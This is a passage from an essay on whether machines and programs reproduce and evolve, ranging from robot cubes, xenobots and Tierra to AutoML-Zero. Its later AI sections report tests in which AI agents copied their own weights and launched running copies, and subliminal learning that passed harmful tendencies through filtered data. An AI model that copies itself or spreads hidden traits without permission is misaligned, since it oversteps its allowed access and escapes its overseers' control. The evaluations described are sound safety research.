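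Griesemer cares about matter because a blueprint is useless unless the receiver can already read it and act on it. An egg brings much of the necessary machinery with it, so it depends less on its surroundings. A photocopied page depends on a machine far more complex than the page, and on the people who repair that machine and supply its parts. Von Neumann's machine seems to fail Griesemer's test because it builds its offspring from parts floating in the lake.

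Retroviruses such as HIV are the main counterexample. A retrovirus gets its genes copied into a cell's DNA, and the cell then makes new virus particles from its own materials. The offspring contain none of the parent's material, except by accident, yet retroviruses evolve. Godfrey-Smith concludes that material overlap is common in nature but that natural selection doesn't need it. Griesemer (2013), in *Scaffolded Development*, replies that HIV does count as a reproducer, because its interactions with the cell help it to develop and create more complicated material relations than Godfrey-Smith allows. He has also said that his main concern was that parents should cause their progeny. But if any chain of physical causes is enough, photocopying also counts as reproduction, so the material overlap requirement distinguishes reproduction from copying only if it is applied strictly.

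Godfrey-Smith counts viruses as reproducers by distinguishing three kinds of reproducer. A "simple" reproducer, such as a bacterium, uses its own machinery and takes only energy and raw materials from outside. A "collective" reproducer has parts that can themselves reproduce, largely by their own means. A "scaffolded" reproducer, such as a virus or a chromosome, relies on something else to reproduce it, or is reproduced along with a larger unit. Butler's example of the bee and the clover fits this scheme, because scaffolded reproduction counts as reproduction.

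The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela set a much higher standard in *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980). They called a system autopoietic, or self-producing, if its processes continually make the components that sustain those processes and form its boundary. A living cell, for example, makes its own enzymes and membrane. A car factory is allopoietic, meaning that it produces something other than itself. Maturana and Varela held that only a self-producing system can reproduce itself, because a system must first exist as a unit that maintains its own organisation. Their account describes well what cells have that factories lack, but it is too narrow a test of reproduction for evolutionary purposes because it excludes viruses.

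### Robot cubes and xenobots

*Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) described robots that could physically copy themselves, which the three had built with Hod Lipson at Cornell University. Each robot was a tower of identical cubes about ten centimetres across. Each cube had electromagnets on its faces, a motor that swivelled one half against the other, and the complete program for replication. To copy itself, a tower of four bent over and set its top cube on the table. The three remaining cubes then fetched new ones from "feeding stations" and added them to the first. Because a tower can't reach over another of the same height, the unfinished copy helped by standing itself up. Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves* reports that the process took two and a half minutes.

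The experimenters supplied the cubes, and the robots drew power from contacts on the table. In *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), Cornell's account of the work, Lipson argues that self-replication is a matter of degree and depends on the surroundings. Rabbits replicate well in a forest, poorly in a desert and dreadfully in deep space. That is a fair answer to anyone who demands complete independence, but the robots were given finished modules, each with a motor and a copy of the program, rather than raw material like the grass a rabbit eats. Von Neumann had warned against starting from such capable parts.

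The cubes satisfy part of Griesemer's requirement, since the parent gives one of its own cubes to its offspring. But that cube contains nothing that the supplied cubes lack. The robots also seem unable to pass on a variation, because stacking a new cube doesn't rewrite the program inside it. A change to the parent's program wouldn't reach the cubes waiting at the feeding stations.

Xenobots are small clusters of living frog cells. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) found that xenobots moving through a dish of loose cells could push some of those cells together into new clusters, which looked and moved like the originals. Nobody had bred or genetically altered the cells to do this. Almost all organisms reproduce by growing and then splitting or shedding offspring, but xenobots do it by moving, so Kriegman and colleagues call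 their method "kinematic".

They also had an AI program search for parent shapes that would replicate better. It found a C shape, like Pac-Man, and Blackiston built parents to match. In the Wyss Institute's *Team builds first living robots—that can reproduce*, the roboticist Josh Bongard says these parents produced four generations of descendants. But the picture published with the announcement shows a C-shaped parent beside a ball-shaped offspring. The C shape improved reproduction but was not inherited, so selection among the xenobots could not have refined it as breeders refine a crop.

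### Six cases compared

The table applies the four criteria to the cubes, the xenobots and four other cases. It uses "material overlap" in the strict sense that parts of the parent become parts of the offspring.

| Case | Copying with inherited variation | Material overlap | Scaffolded reproduction | Self-production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly line | No. Its products come from a separate design | No | No. It neither copies itself nor gets copied by its products | No. It makes something else |
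| Computer virus | Yes. Copies carry any change to its code | No. Only a pattern passes | Yes. The infected computer does the copying | No |
| Robot cubes | Copying, but no clear way to inherit a change | Partly. One cube passes, but it adds nothing special | Partly. The robot assembles, and people supply finished cubes | No. It can't make a cube |
| Xenobots | Copying for a few generations, but the designed shape isn't inherited | No. Offspring form from loose cells | Partly. They gather the cells, and people supply them | The cells, yes; the cluster, doubtful |
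| Copied model weights | Yes. Copies carry any change to the numbers | No. Only a pattern passes | Yes. Computers and their operators do the copying | No |
| Model that helps to train its successor | Partly. Some traits can pass, but the successor isn't a copy | No | Partly. People and training code do most of the work | No |

All six would pass Butler's own test, so it is a poor way to tell them apart. An assembly line is a more serious candidate for reproduction only if it is part of a larger group of machines that also makes new assembly lines.

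Of the four criteria, inherited variation is the most informative about evolution, because it predicts whether selection can accumulate improvements. Computer viruses and copied weights meet it much as biological viruses do. If a developer changes one copy of a model and that copy proves popular, every later copy made from it has the change. A thousand unaltered copies also count as a thousand individuals on Godfrey-Smith's view, just as a thousand identical bacteria would.

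AI models that help train their successors are harder to classify. A company usually trains a new model from fresh weights, often with help from older models that write code, produce examples or grade answers. The older models supply no part of the new network directly, so the new model can inherit from them only through training.

### Inheritance between AI models

A model can pass traits to another through data that appear unrelated to those traits. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then trained a "student" on the rest. The student started as the same model as the teacher, but without the instruction. It named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% afterwards. In other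 experiments, students acquired a teacher's tendency to give harmful answers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A short calculation helps to explain why. Suppose that the two start with the same weights and that the teacher's weights then change by a small amount d. Let J be a table recording how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jd. One small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

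s = ηJᵀJd

where η sets the size of the step and Jᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether this change points in the same direction as the teacher's, multiply the two weight by weight and add up the results:

d · s = η|Jd|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student against the teacher's change, and usually moves the student partly in the same direction. This holds whether the outputs concern owls or numbers. If the two models start from different weights, the same outputs no longer correspond to the same changes inside the network, and the argument fails. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version of this result.

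This is good evidence of inheritance, in the sense that a trait passes from one model to another without anyone choosing to include it in the data. It is weaker evidence of reproduction, because the student was already a working model and the teacher changed one of its traits. Prions are a similar case in biology. They are misfolded proteins that make other proteins of the same kind misfold, and Godfrey-Smith doubts that they really reproduce, because they reshape proteins that already exist. A successor trained on its predecessor's outputs from the beginning would be more like an offspring, but with fresh weights it would lack the shared starting point that the subliminal effect depends on. It could still learn its predecessor's habits by imitating text that displays them.

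Developers also adapt existing models by copying their weights and training the copies further, which is called fine-tuning. Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg traced the resulting family trees in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). They examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and compared traits recorded in the models' descriptions, such as language and licence. Models from the same family were more alike than unrelated ones, but models adapted from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than they resembled the parent.

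That is unusual for asexual reproduction. Suppose that each fine-tuning changes a certain trait with probability m. A child then matches its parent with probability 1 − m. If every change leads to the same new value, two siblings match when both have changed or neither has, which has probability

(1 − m)² + m²

With m = 0.1, children match their parents 90% of the time and siblings match each other 82% of the time. With m = 0.7, the figures are 30% and 58%. Siblings match each other more often than they match their parents only when m exceeds one half, so in this simple model the mutations have to be both frequent and in a shared direction.

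Laufer and colleagues found such directions in the data. For example, models that began with several languages tended to have English-only descendants, and licences drifted towards more permissive terms, often in breach of the original licence. These changes reflect choices that many developers made for similar reasons. The trees show descent with modification, but most of it resembles selective breeding more than random mutation. The study also takes its traits from descriptions, which developers may copy or fill in carelessly, so it measures inheritance of behaviour only indirectly.

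### Can an AI system copy itself?

In all these examples, people decide when to copy a model. Several groups have tested whether a model working as an agent can make and start a copy of itself. Xudong Pan, Jiarun Dai and colleagues at Fudan University reported in *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2024) that agents built on two openly available models succeeded in 50% and 90% of trials. A trial counted as a success if a separate copy was running at the end. In a 2025 follow-up, they reported that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves.

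The agents had access to their own weights and a suitable computer, and the researchers had asked them to replicate. The results therefore show that these agents could carry out the technical task, but not that they would try it unprompted or manage it against a company's security measures.

*RepliBench* (2025), by Sid Black, Asa Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, divides self-replication into 20 groups of tasks, which involve obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, setting up copies and keeping them running. The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level in nine. This is a generous test, because an agent that succeeds only 7% of the time has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten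 independent tries, and a real attempt would require many steps to succeed in sequence. Black and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of replicating on their own, but could already do many of the component tasks and were improving quickly.

The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says the success rate of leading models on its self-replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Both figures come from simplified, controlled settings, and the Institute thought models were still unlikely to succeed under real conditions. An agent that did succeed would cause its own copying, which a passive file of weights can't do. It would still be a scaffolded reproducer, because its copy would run on a computer that people and other machines had built.

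## Can a computer find better programs by trying changes at random?

A program that only makes exact copies of itself will never improve. It needs changes and a way to keep the good ones. The simplest way to produce changes is at random, which Turing suggested in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* in 1950. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, and he calculated that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might produce a program that could pass for an adult in conversation, provided they never threw anything away. Looking for a quicker way, he proposed writing a much simpler program that imitated a child's mind and then educating it.

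Turing didn't expect anyone to get the child machine right at the first attempt. An experimenter would teach one, then try another and see which learned better. He compared this with evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because the survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage. The experimenter also doesn't have to rely on random changes, since someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

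Turing wrote that he had tried this himself and taught one child machine a few things, but that his method was too unorthodox for the result to count as a real success. He gave no details. Taylor, Dorin and Korb (2015), in *Digital Genesis*, trace the idea to a report Turing wrote in 1948. The director of his laboratory, a grandson of Charles Darwin, dismissed the report as a "schoolboy essay". According to *Digital Genesis*, people seem to have independently thought of running evolution on a computer as many as ten times in the 1940s and 1950s.

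Turing also recommended including a random element in a learning machine. His example was finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The only answer is 81, since 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81. Counting up from 51 reaches it on the 31st try, while drawing at random from the 149 candidates takes 149 tries on average if numbers can repeat. Counting is faster here, but a systematic search can start in an enormous block with no solutions. Random draws avoid that risk, and they work quickly if solutions are common. Turing preferred the random method because he thought a very large number of different behaviours would probably satisfy a machine's teacher. He was guessing how common good programs are, which later experimenters measured.

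### Friedberg's learning machine

In Friedberg's 1958 experiment, a computer wrote programs at random, tested them and kept scores, with no experimenter tracing the causes of weaknesses. The programs were for a second, very simple computer, which existed only as a simulation. Each program had 64 instructions, each in its own numbered location. In a typical task, the program had to take two bits from memory, compute their AND (1 if both bits are 1, otherwise 0) and put the result in a particular place.

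One trial went as follows:

1. A generating routine filled the 64 locations with instructions.
2. The simulated computer ran the program.
3. The system recorded whether the right bit had appeared in the right place.
4. After a success, every instruction in the program gained credit, which made it more likely to appear in the same location in later programs.

Even if each location could hold only two instructions, there would be 2⁶⁴ possible programs, or about 18 billion billion. The scores were supposed to make the search manageable. Friedberg summarized the procedure as choosing, for each location, the instruction most often associated with a successful result.

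Friedberg reported "limited success". The machine learned some extremely simple tasks, but Marvin Minsky pointed out in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) that it took about 1,000 times longer than it would have taken to ignore the scores and write a new random program for every trial.

Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959), in the second part of *A Learning Machine*, tried to improve the method by changing the generator and the scoring, and sometimes by starting the machine with a few useful instructions. By Minsky's account, these changes improved the results to only slightly worse than chance. They also ran versions without the scoring and concluded from the comparison that grading individual instructions can help a machine learn. Minsky thought each change had helped only by making the search more random, and he wanted to see at least one result better than chance before anyone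 credited the learning mechanism. Both sides could be right about the numbers, because scoring may help a machine that searches badly even if that machine still does worse than one that searches more widely without scores.

### Why the scores didn't help

Minsky blamed credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of a program are responsible for its success. Suppose one instruction stores a result in either box 5 or box 6, and a later instruction reads from one of those boxes. The program works only if both instructions use the same box.

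| First instruction | Second instruction | Does the program work? |
|---|---|---|
| Store in box 5 | Read from box 5 | Yes |
| Store in box 5 | Read from box 6 | No |
| Store in box 6 | Read from box 5 | No |
| Store in box 6 | Read from box 6 | Yes |

If the computer tries all four combinations equally often, each of the four instructions succeeds half the time. Their scores stay level however long the experiment runs, because success depends on how the instructions are paired. Minsky argued that this is normal in programming, since a working program succeeds through groups of instructions, such as subroutines, and the groups themselves work in hierarchies. He made the same point about chess, arguing that if a win depends on a million decisions, giving each one a millionth of the credit makes sense only when the decisions contribute more or less independently.

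A bare success or failure also carries very little information. Suppose one program in 200,000 works, so that the chance of success is p = 1/200,000. The average information in the result of one trial, in bits, is

p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)) ≈ 0.0001

About 10,000 such trials provide as much information as one yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Turing recognized this difficulty in 1950, when he wrote that a pupil who receives only rewards and punishments can't receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments. In his example, a child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. Turing therefore wanted teachers to be able to give the machine orders in a language as well.

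Friedberg's machine had another difficulty, which Minsky called the "mesa phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills. Many successful searches work by hill-climbing. The searcher turns each dial on a machine slightly, sees whether the score rises or falls, moves in the best direction and repeats. The number of small tests needed to find that direction grows only in proportion to the number of dials, from about 100 tests for 100 dials to about 200 for 200, even though each extra dial multiplies the number of possible combinations.

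Hill-climbing needs small changes to have small effects on the score, but changing one instruction in a program usually has either no effect or a very large one. If a run uses only eight of a program's 64 instructions, seven out of eight single changes affect an instruction that never runs. The next trial tests the same behaviour again, whereas a completely new random program is at least a new guess. Friedberg and his colleagues partly blamed such small steps for the machine's slowness.

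Feedback can make random changes much more effective when it identifies the part that failed. Claude Shannon's *Computers and Automata* (1953) describes a machine built by McCallum and Smith for logic puzzles with up to seven true-or-false variables. It could try all 128 combinations in order, but it tended to reach a solution sooner by checking each condition separately and repeatedly switching only the variables in conditions that were not yet met. The machine could get stuck in a cycle this way, so its designers wanted the switching to be as random as possible.

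### The cost of needing two things at once

In March 1959, Howard Campaigne's *Some experiments in machine learning* raised a more general objection. Friedberg's machine had failed several hundred thousand times before its first success, on one of the simplest tasks he could think of. A task combining two such tasks would take several hundred thousand times as long, perhaps a million hours of computing, or 114 years.

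To see where this comes from, suppose that a random program has a 1 in 200,000 chance of performing the first task and, independently, a 1 in 200,000 chance of performing the second. The chance that it performs both is

1/200,000 × 1/200,000 = 1/40,000,000,000

so a search that can recognise only the complete solution needs 40 billion trials on average. Now suppose that the test can recognise a solution to the first task. The search finds one after 200,000 trials on average, saves it, and spends another 200,000 looking for the second. The total is 400,000, or 100,000 times fewer.

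If each of k parts takes an average of n trials to find, finding them all at once takes an average of nᵏ trials, while finding them one after another takes k × n. The times in the table assume a computer that tests 10,000 programs a second.

| Parts needed | All at once | One after another |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 trials (20 seconds) | 200,000 trials (20 seconds) |
| 2 | 40 billion (46 days) | 400,000 (40 seconds) |
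| 3 | 8 million billion (25,000 years) | 600,000 (one minute) |

The objection is correct for a search that has to find everything at once, but it doesn't apply to all trial and error. To avoid it, a search needs a test that can detect a partial solution, which Friedberg's test of the final bit could not do. The search also has to protect the first part while it changes the rest, and the parts have to fit together once found. In real programs, a good first part may make the second easier to find, in which case multiplying the two numbers overestimates the work.

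Friedberg and colleagues had some success in this way. Their system did better when it could split problems and handle the parts in order of difficulty. Minsky noted that this demonstration didn't use the scoring of instructions. He concluded that a learning system needs a graded series of problems, each solvable in reasonable time by combining methods it has already learned. Otherwise, it must start with advanced abilities or rely on "fantastic exploratory processes" perhaps found only in the history of life.

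### Breeding programs

Genetic programming keeps a population of programs and scores each one. The better programs have more offspring, so credit goes to complete programs instead of single instructions. John Koza's *Human-competitive machine invention by means of genetic programming* (2008) lists the sources of variation, which include mutation, duplicating or deleting pieces, and recombination (crossover).

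Recombination swaps pieces between two programs. Suppose that the goal is a formula for x² + y, and the population contains these two candidates:

(x × x) + 3  and  y × 5

Swapping the 3 in the first for the y in the second produces

(x × x) + y  and  3 × 5

*Going back to our roots* (2005) explains that programs in early genetic programming were usually trees, in which any branch can replace another. Later versions also used plain sequences of instructions. The programs could grow or shrink during the search, unlike Friedberg's, which always had 64 instructions.

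Recombination can bring together parts that evolved in different programs, which might avoid Campaigne's multiplication. But each part has to survive until it is combined with the others. The formula (x × x) + 3 may beat most of its rivals and leave many offspring if the score measures average error, but if the score only records whether a formula is exactly right, it does no better than any other wrong formula.

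The method can also search for ways of learning. In *Dynamical transitions in the evolution of learning algorithms by selection* (2002), the programs in the population were learning rules for a perceptron, a very simple neural network. The more efficiently a rule taught the network, the more offspring it had. The study also notes that two programs with exactly the same results can have different prospects, because they pass different symbols to their offspring. A change that doesn't affect the score may therefore still make a later improvement possible, which partly answers Minsky's complaint about flat areas.

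Koza argued that genetic programming now routinely matched human designers. Researchers had used it to reinvent six patented lens systems, and others had evolved an antenna for a NASA mission. But *New Evolutionary Computation Models and their Applications to Machine Learning* (2021), which supports the method, concedes that it generally can't produce large programs. Both assessments can be right because the two problems differ. A small change to a lens usually makes it focus slightly better or worse, so its score can guide a search, while a large program has many parts that are useless until the others work.

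People usually have to devise the score, which can be hard. Ideally, it would measure how close a candidate is to a correct program, but nobody has the correct program during the search. Mandal, Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fitness Functions for Machine Programming*, trained neural networks to predict this ideal score. The predictions, together with an extra search for correct programs near promising candidates, helped their system find more correct programs than several leading methods while trying fewer candidates.

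### Evolving learning algorithms from arithmetic

Esteban Real, Chen Liang and colleagues (2020) provide the clearest measurements of random search against evolution in *AutoML-Zero*. They wanted a computer to discover complete machine-learning algorithms using only simple mathematical operations. Earlier automated searches had mostly arranged complex components designed by experts.

Each candidate program has three parts. Setup prepares the memory, Predict takes an example and gives an answer, and Learn uses the right answer to adjust the memory. The system chose from 65 operations at roughly high-school level, such as adding, multiplying and taking a sine. Real and colleagues deliberately left out derivatives and all concepts from machine learning.

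The evolutionary search keeps a population of perhaps several hundred programs and repeats a short cycle:

1. Remove the oldest program.
2. Pick a few programs at random, typically ten, and choose the best of them.
3. Copy it.
4. Usually change the copy at random, by adding or removing an instruction, changing one detail of an instruction, or replacing all the instructions in one of the three parts.

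Real and colleagues first compared random search with evolution on linear regression, which means fitting a straight-line relationship to data. They counted a program as acceptable if it had a lower error than a standard method written by people. Random search found one acceptable program in every ten million. Evolution was five times as efficient, even though counting at most one success per evolutionary run biased the comparison against it.

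As the tasks became harder, acceptable programs became much rarer, as few as one in 10¹² on one task that looked trivial, and evolution's advantage over random search grew. When the data no longer followed a straight line, random search found no acceptable programs. These figures also make random search look more effective than it would otherwise be, because Real and colleagues allowed only the necessary operations in these tests and fixed each program's length to that of a known solution.

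The harder data came from small neural networks with random weights, called "teachers", and evolution had to find programs that reproduced their answers. When candidates were tested on a single teacher, evolution copied that teacher's weights into the program as fixed numbers. When candidates were tested on as many as 100 teachers, no fixed set of weights would work, and evolution produced a program that learned the weights from examples. It had rediscovered backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly.

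Real and colleagues then removed most of the restrictions. Starting from empty programs, the system searched for algorithms that could tell two kinds of object apart in small, simplified photographs. Each search used 10,000 processes and usually ran for five days. At the speeds they report, that would be enough to test on the order of ten trillion candidates. In 13 of 20 experiments, the result beat a two-layer neural network designed by people. On full-sized versions of the pictures, the best algorithm classified 84.1% correctly, compared with 82.2% for the two-layer network and 77.7% for a simpler method. The comparison was fair because they used as much computing to tune the other two methods as to find and tune the evolved algorithm.

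The winning program contained several techniques that people already knew, including a way of combining the weights from different stages of training. Real and colleagues attribute evolution's success to intermediate discoveries like these. Each one improves the score, so the search can keep it and build on it, as in the right-hand column of the table above. The search didn't need crossover, which swaps pieces between programs, and the preliminary version they tried didn't help.

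The changes also depended on the problem. When the search started with a working neural network and very few training examples, 8 of 30 runs evolved programs that added random noise, which makes a network less likely to memorise its examples. None of the 30 runs with more examples did so. When training had to be fast, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that fell over time, compared with 3 of 30 when training could take longer.

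People still did a lot of the work. They built the test, tuned the constants in the winning program and worked out what its untidy code did. The available operations also limited what the search could find. Programs had no loops, so evolution would have had to discover each layer of a deep network separately. The evolved algorithm beat a simple network but was far worse than the best image classifiers of 2020. Still, it is much stronger evidence than anything Friedberg had that evolution can find a learning method from very simple parts.

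### When random search is hard to beat

A year earlier, random search had done surprisingly well on a different problem, neural architecture search, which looks for a good arrangement of a network's layers and connections. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, by Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar (2019), compared random search with a leading method, ENAS, on two standard tests, one using text and one using images. The random search, which stopped training poor candidates early, did at least as well as ENAS on both.

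They also tried random search with weight-sharing, in which candidates share trained weights instead of each learning its own from scratch. This gave the best result of any neural architecture search up to then on the text test, and a highly competitive one on the images.

Real and colleagues offer an explanation. Experts had built the search spaces from components they already knew to be good, so a large share of the possible networks worked well. Suppose that one design in 20 is good enough. The chance that 60 random designs include at least one of them is

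1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

and a cleverer search has little left to improve. This matters when a company reports that its AI has designed a better network. Most of the achievement may belong to the people who chose the components, and a random search over the same components would show how much the AI had added. Li and Talwalkar's comparison covers only two tests, but it's a good reason to ask for that baseline every time.

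### Giving the search a direction

Evolution learns from each test only how good a candidate is. With some kinds of program, a computer can also calculate which way to change it. Take a learner with a single weight, w, which starts at 0 and should end up at 3, and let its error be (w − 3)². A standard learning step moves the weight from 0 to 6a, where a is the learning rate. The error after the step is

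(6a − 3)²

and its slope with respect to a is

12(6a − 3)

At a = 0.1 the error is 5.76 and the slope is −28.8. Because the slope is negative, a higher learning rate would reduce the error, so the computer can adjust the rate in the right direction without trying any alternatives. At a = 0.5 the slope is zero, and the learner gets the right answer in one step.

Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this principle on a far larger scale in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in *Nature* in 2025. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. People normally write the learning rule, which determines how the agent changes after each experience. Oh and colleagues used a neural network as the rule instead. Many agents used it to learn different video games. The system calculated how small changes to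 the network's weights would have affected the agents' later rewards, then adjusted the weights in the direction expected to increase reward.

The resulting rule beat all existing rules on a well-known set of Atari games. It also beat several leading methods on tests that were not used to discover it, so it had not simply adapted to the Atari games.

Knowing which direction to move helps more as the number of weights grows. In a smooth landscape, about half of all very small random changes are improvements. But with a million weights, a typical random change moves only about a thousandth as far in the best direction as a step of the same length that follows the slope. Testing each weight separately, as in Minsky's hill-climbing, would reveal the slope but take about a million tests. Backpropagation calculates the slope for all the weights together, usually with about as much computation as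 a few runs of the network.

This method works only when the rule can change gradually. There is nothing halfway between an instruction to add and an instruction to jump to another line, so the method can't be applied directly to Friedberg's programs. Oh and colleagues chose the general form of a network, and their search could adjust the numbers in it, whereas AutoML-Zero could add a new instruction anywhere in a program. AutoML-Zero's programs are also easier to read than a table of weights, although they still took effort to interpret. Turing suggested that someone should trace the cause of a weakness and think of a cure. That gives the search a direction even where there is no slope to follow, and a language model can now do it.

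Random and directed search can also work together. In AutoML-Zero, random changes and selection produced backpropagation, which calculates whether to raise or lower each of a model's weights to reduce its error. Finding it took an enormous number of trials, but a program that contains it can learn new tasks without repeating that search.

### When chance is enough

Whether random search is practical depends mainly on how common good programs are and how quickly a computer can test them. If a fraction p of programs are good, the chance of finding none in N independent trials is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is about 5% when N = 3/p. At 10,000 tests a second, a single processor core would need about 50 minutes to have a 95% chance of finding one of AutoML-Zero's one-in-ten-million programs. For a one-in-10¹² program, it would need nine and a half years, or about eight hours with 10,000 cores. Friedberg couldn't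 have run either search, so faster computers have made it possible to find rarer programs at random.

That advantage runs out quickly as programs need more parts that are useless without one another. Minsky estimated that even an extremely fast parallel computer made of all the particles in the galaxy could not follow every path through a game of chess. By Campaigne's arithmetic, each extra part makes the search 200,000 times longer, so a computer a million times faster could find programs with only one more part in the same time. If the search could recognise each part and save it, the same computer could find programs with a million times as many parts.

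## Do programs that copy themselves evolve new abilities?

In genetic programming and AutoML-Zero, people write the scoring rule, and the search software copies the programs that do best. In other experiments, the programs copy themselves. They share limited memory and processor time, and those that copy themselves fastest or most reliably become common, so nobody has to write a scoring rule. These programs have evolved abilities that surprised the experimenters, but most of those abilities only help a program get copied.

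Nils Aall Barricelli, a Norwegian-Italian researcher, began on graph paper with a row of squares, each empty or holding a whole number. At each step, a 3 copied itself three squares to one side, and a −3 copied itself three squares to the other. If two numbers landed on the same square, a different number appeared there, as a mutation. The row settled into a stable state, and Barricelli complained that its numbers would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers". *From Idea to Reality* recounts that he then changed the rules so that a number could copy itself only with the help of another number nearby. When he ran this version in 1953, on a computer at von Neumann's institute in Princeton, groups of mutually dependent numbers formed and spread, and parasites appeared among them.

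### Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray wanted to start with a working self-copier and see how much variety could evolve from it. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) explains that he built a simulated computer, Tierra, because almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks the program. Tierra's language had only 32 instructions. A program jumped to another part of its code by searching nearby memory for a matching pattern instead of going to a numbered address.

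Ray wrote one ancestor program, 80 instructions long. It found the patterns that marked its beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved a block of memory that size, copied itself there one instruction at a time and set the copy running. Tierra gave each program a slice of processor time in turn and flipped bits at random. Once the 60,000-instruction memory was 80% full, Tierra began removing programs, mostly old ones and those that made many errors.

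A single flipped bit could create a parasite. The 43rd instruction was part of the pattern that marked the start of the copying routine, and one mutation there changed that pattern into the one that marked the program's end. A program with this mutation measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only its first 45, so its offspring had no copying routine. But Tierra only stopped programs from overwriting each other's memory, so the offspring could find and run a neighbour's copying routine. Since it had only 45 instructions to copy, it competed well against its hosts. When hosts became scarce, many parasites couldn't find a copying routine and died out, and the hosts recovered.

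Some programs also evolved resistance to parasites. When Ray placed a parasite between two 79-instruction programs, it reproduced a little and then disappeared, but the same parasite survived indefinitely with the ancestor as its host. A 51-instruction parasite later got around the resistance. Other programs captured the parasites' processor time. Once a parasite ran their copying routine, it never regained control and copied the other program from then on. These programs drove the parasites to extinction. Some of their descendants could reproduce only beside similar programs, and a 27-instruction cheat evolved that exploited them.

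Ray had not programmed any of these relationships. They also helped to maintain variety. With mutation switched off, he put 20 self-copying programs of different lengths together, and only the eight shortest remained after 30 million instructions. When he added a parasite and ran the world for 35 million instructions, 16 kinds remained, including the parasite.

Tierra is good evidence that self-copying programs can evolve new ways to exploit and resist one another, but much weaker evidence that they can become more intelligent. The smallest self-copier to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger. It was a great improvement by Tierra's standard, but it could do nothing except copy itself.

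### Avida

In Avida, a later system, programs can earn extra processor time by doing calculations. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to study how evolution produces an ability that needs many parts. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction ancestor program, in which 15 instructions did the copying and 35 did nothing.

The ability was a logic function called EQU, which compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs 1 wherever they agree and 0 wherever they differ. Avida's language has only one logic instruction, "nand", which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU needs at least five nands, along with instructions that move the data to the right places. The experimenters also rewarded eight simpler functions. Performing the easiest doubled a program's processor time, while performing EQU multiplied it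 by 32. The rewards multiplied together, so a program that performed all nine functions received 2²⁵ (about 34 million) times as much processor time for its length as one that performed none.

| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU tested more programs on average than those rewarded for everything, 21.5 million against 12.2 million, so they didn't fail for lack of attempts. The shortest EQU program that the experimenters could write had 19 instructions, and the ancestor already contained three of them. There are 26 choices for each of the other 16, which makes

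26¹⁶ ≈ 4 × 10²²

combinations. Other programs also perform EQU, so this overstates the difficulty, but without partial rewards the task was still far too hard for a search of that size. Since no particular simpler function was necessary, there must have been many routes to EQU.

Lenski and colleagues followed one successful lineage mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step, in a program of 60 instructions. It depended on 35 of them, since replacing any one of the 35 with a blank destroyed the function. Of those 35, 22 also served simpler functions. The mutation just before EQU appeared had cut the program's expected rate of reproduction by more than half. When the experimenters reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared, so a search that accepted only improvements would have missed this route.

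Lenski and colleagues answer the complaint that they biased the experiment by rewarding simpler functions. They reply that evolutionary theory requires this, since complex features are supposed to evolve from simpler ones that were already useful. That is a sound defence of Darwin's theory, but the experiment gives much less support to the hope that self-copying alone will produce intelligence, because Avida also relied on an evaluator, for which people chose the nine functions and the reward for each.

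### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray and Lenski's group both started with a human-written self-copier. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started instead with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. Ten of the 256 possible byte values were commands in a very simple language. These commands could move two pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, or repeat a loop. The other values did nothing.

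In each round, or epoch, the software paired the strings at random, joined each pair into a single program of 128 bytes, ran it, and split it back into two strings. A program could overwrite itself and its partner while it ran. The software never scored or copied the programs.

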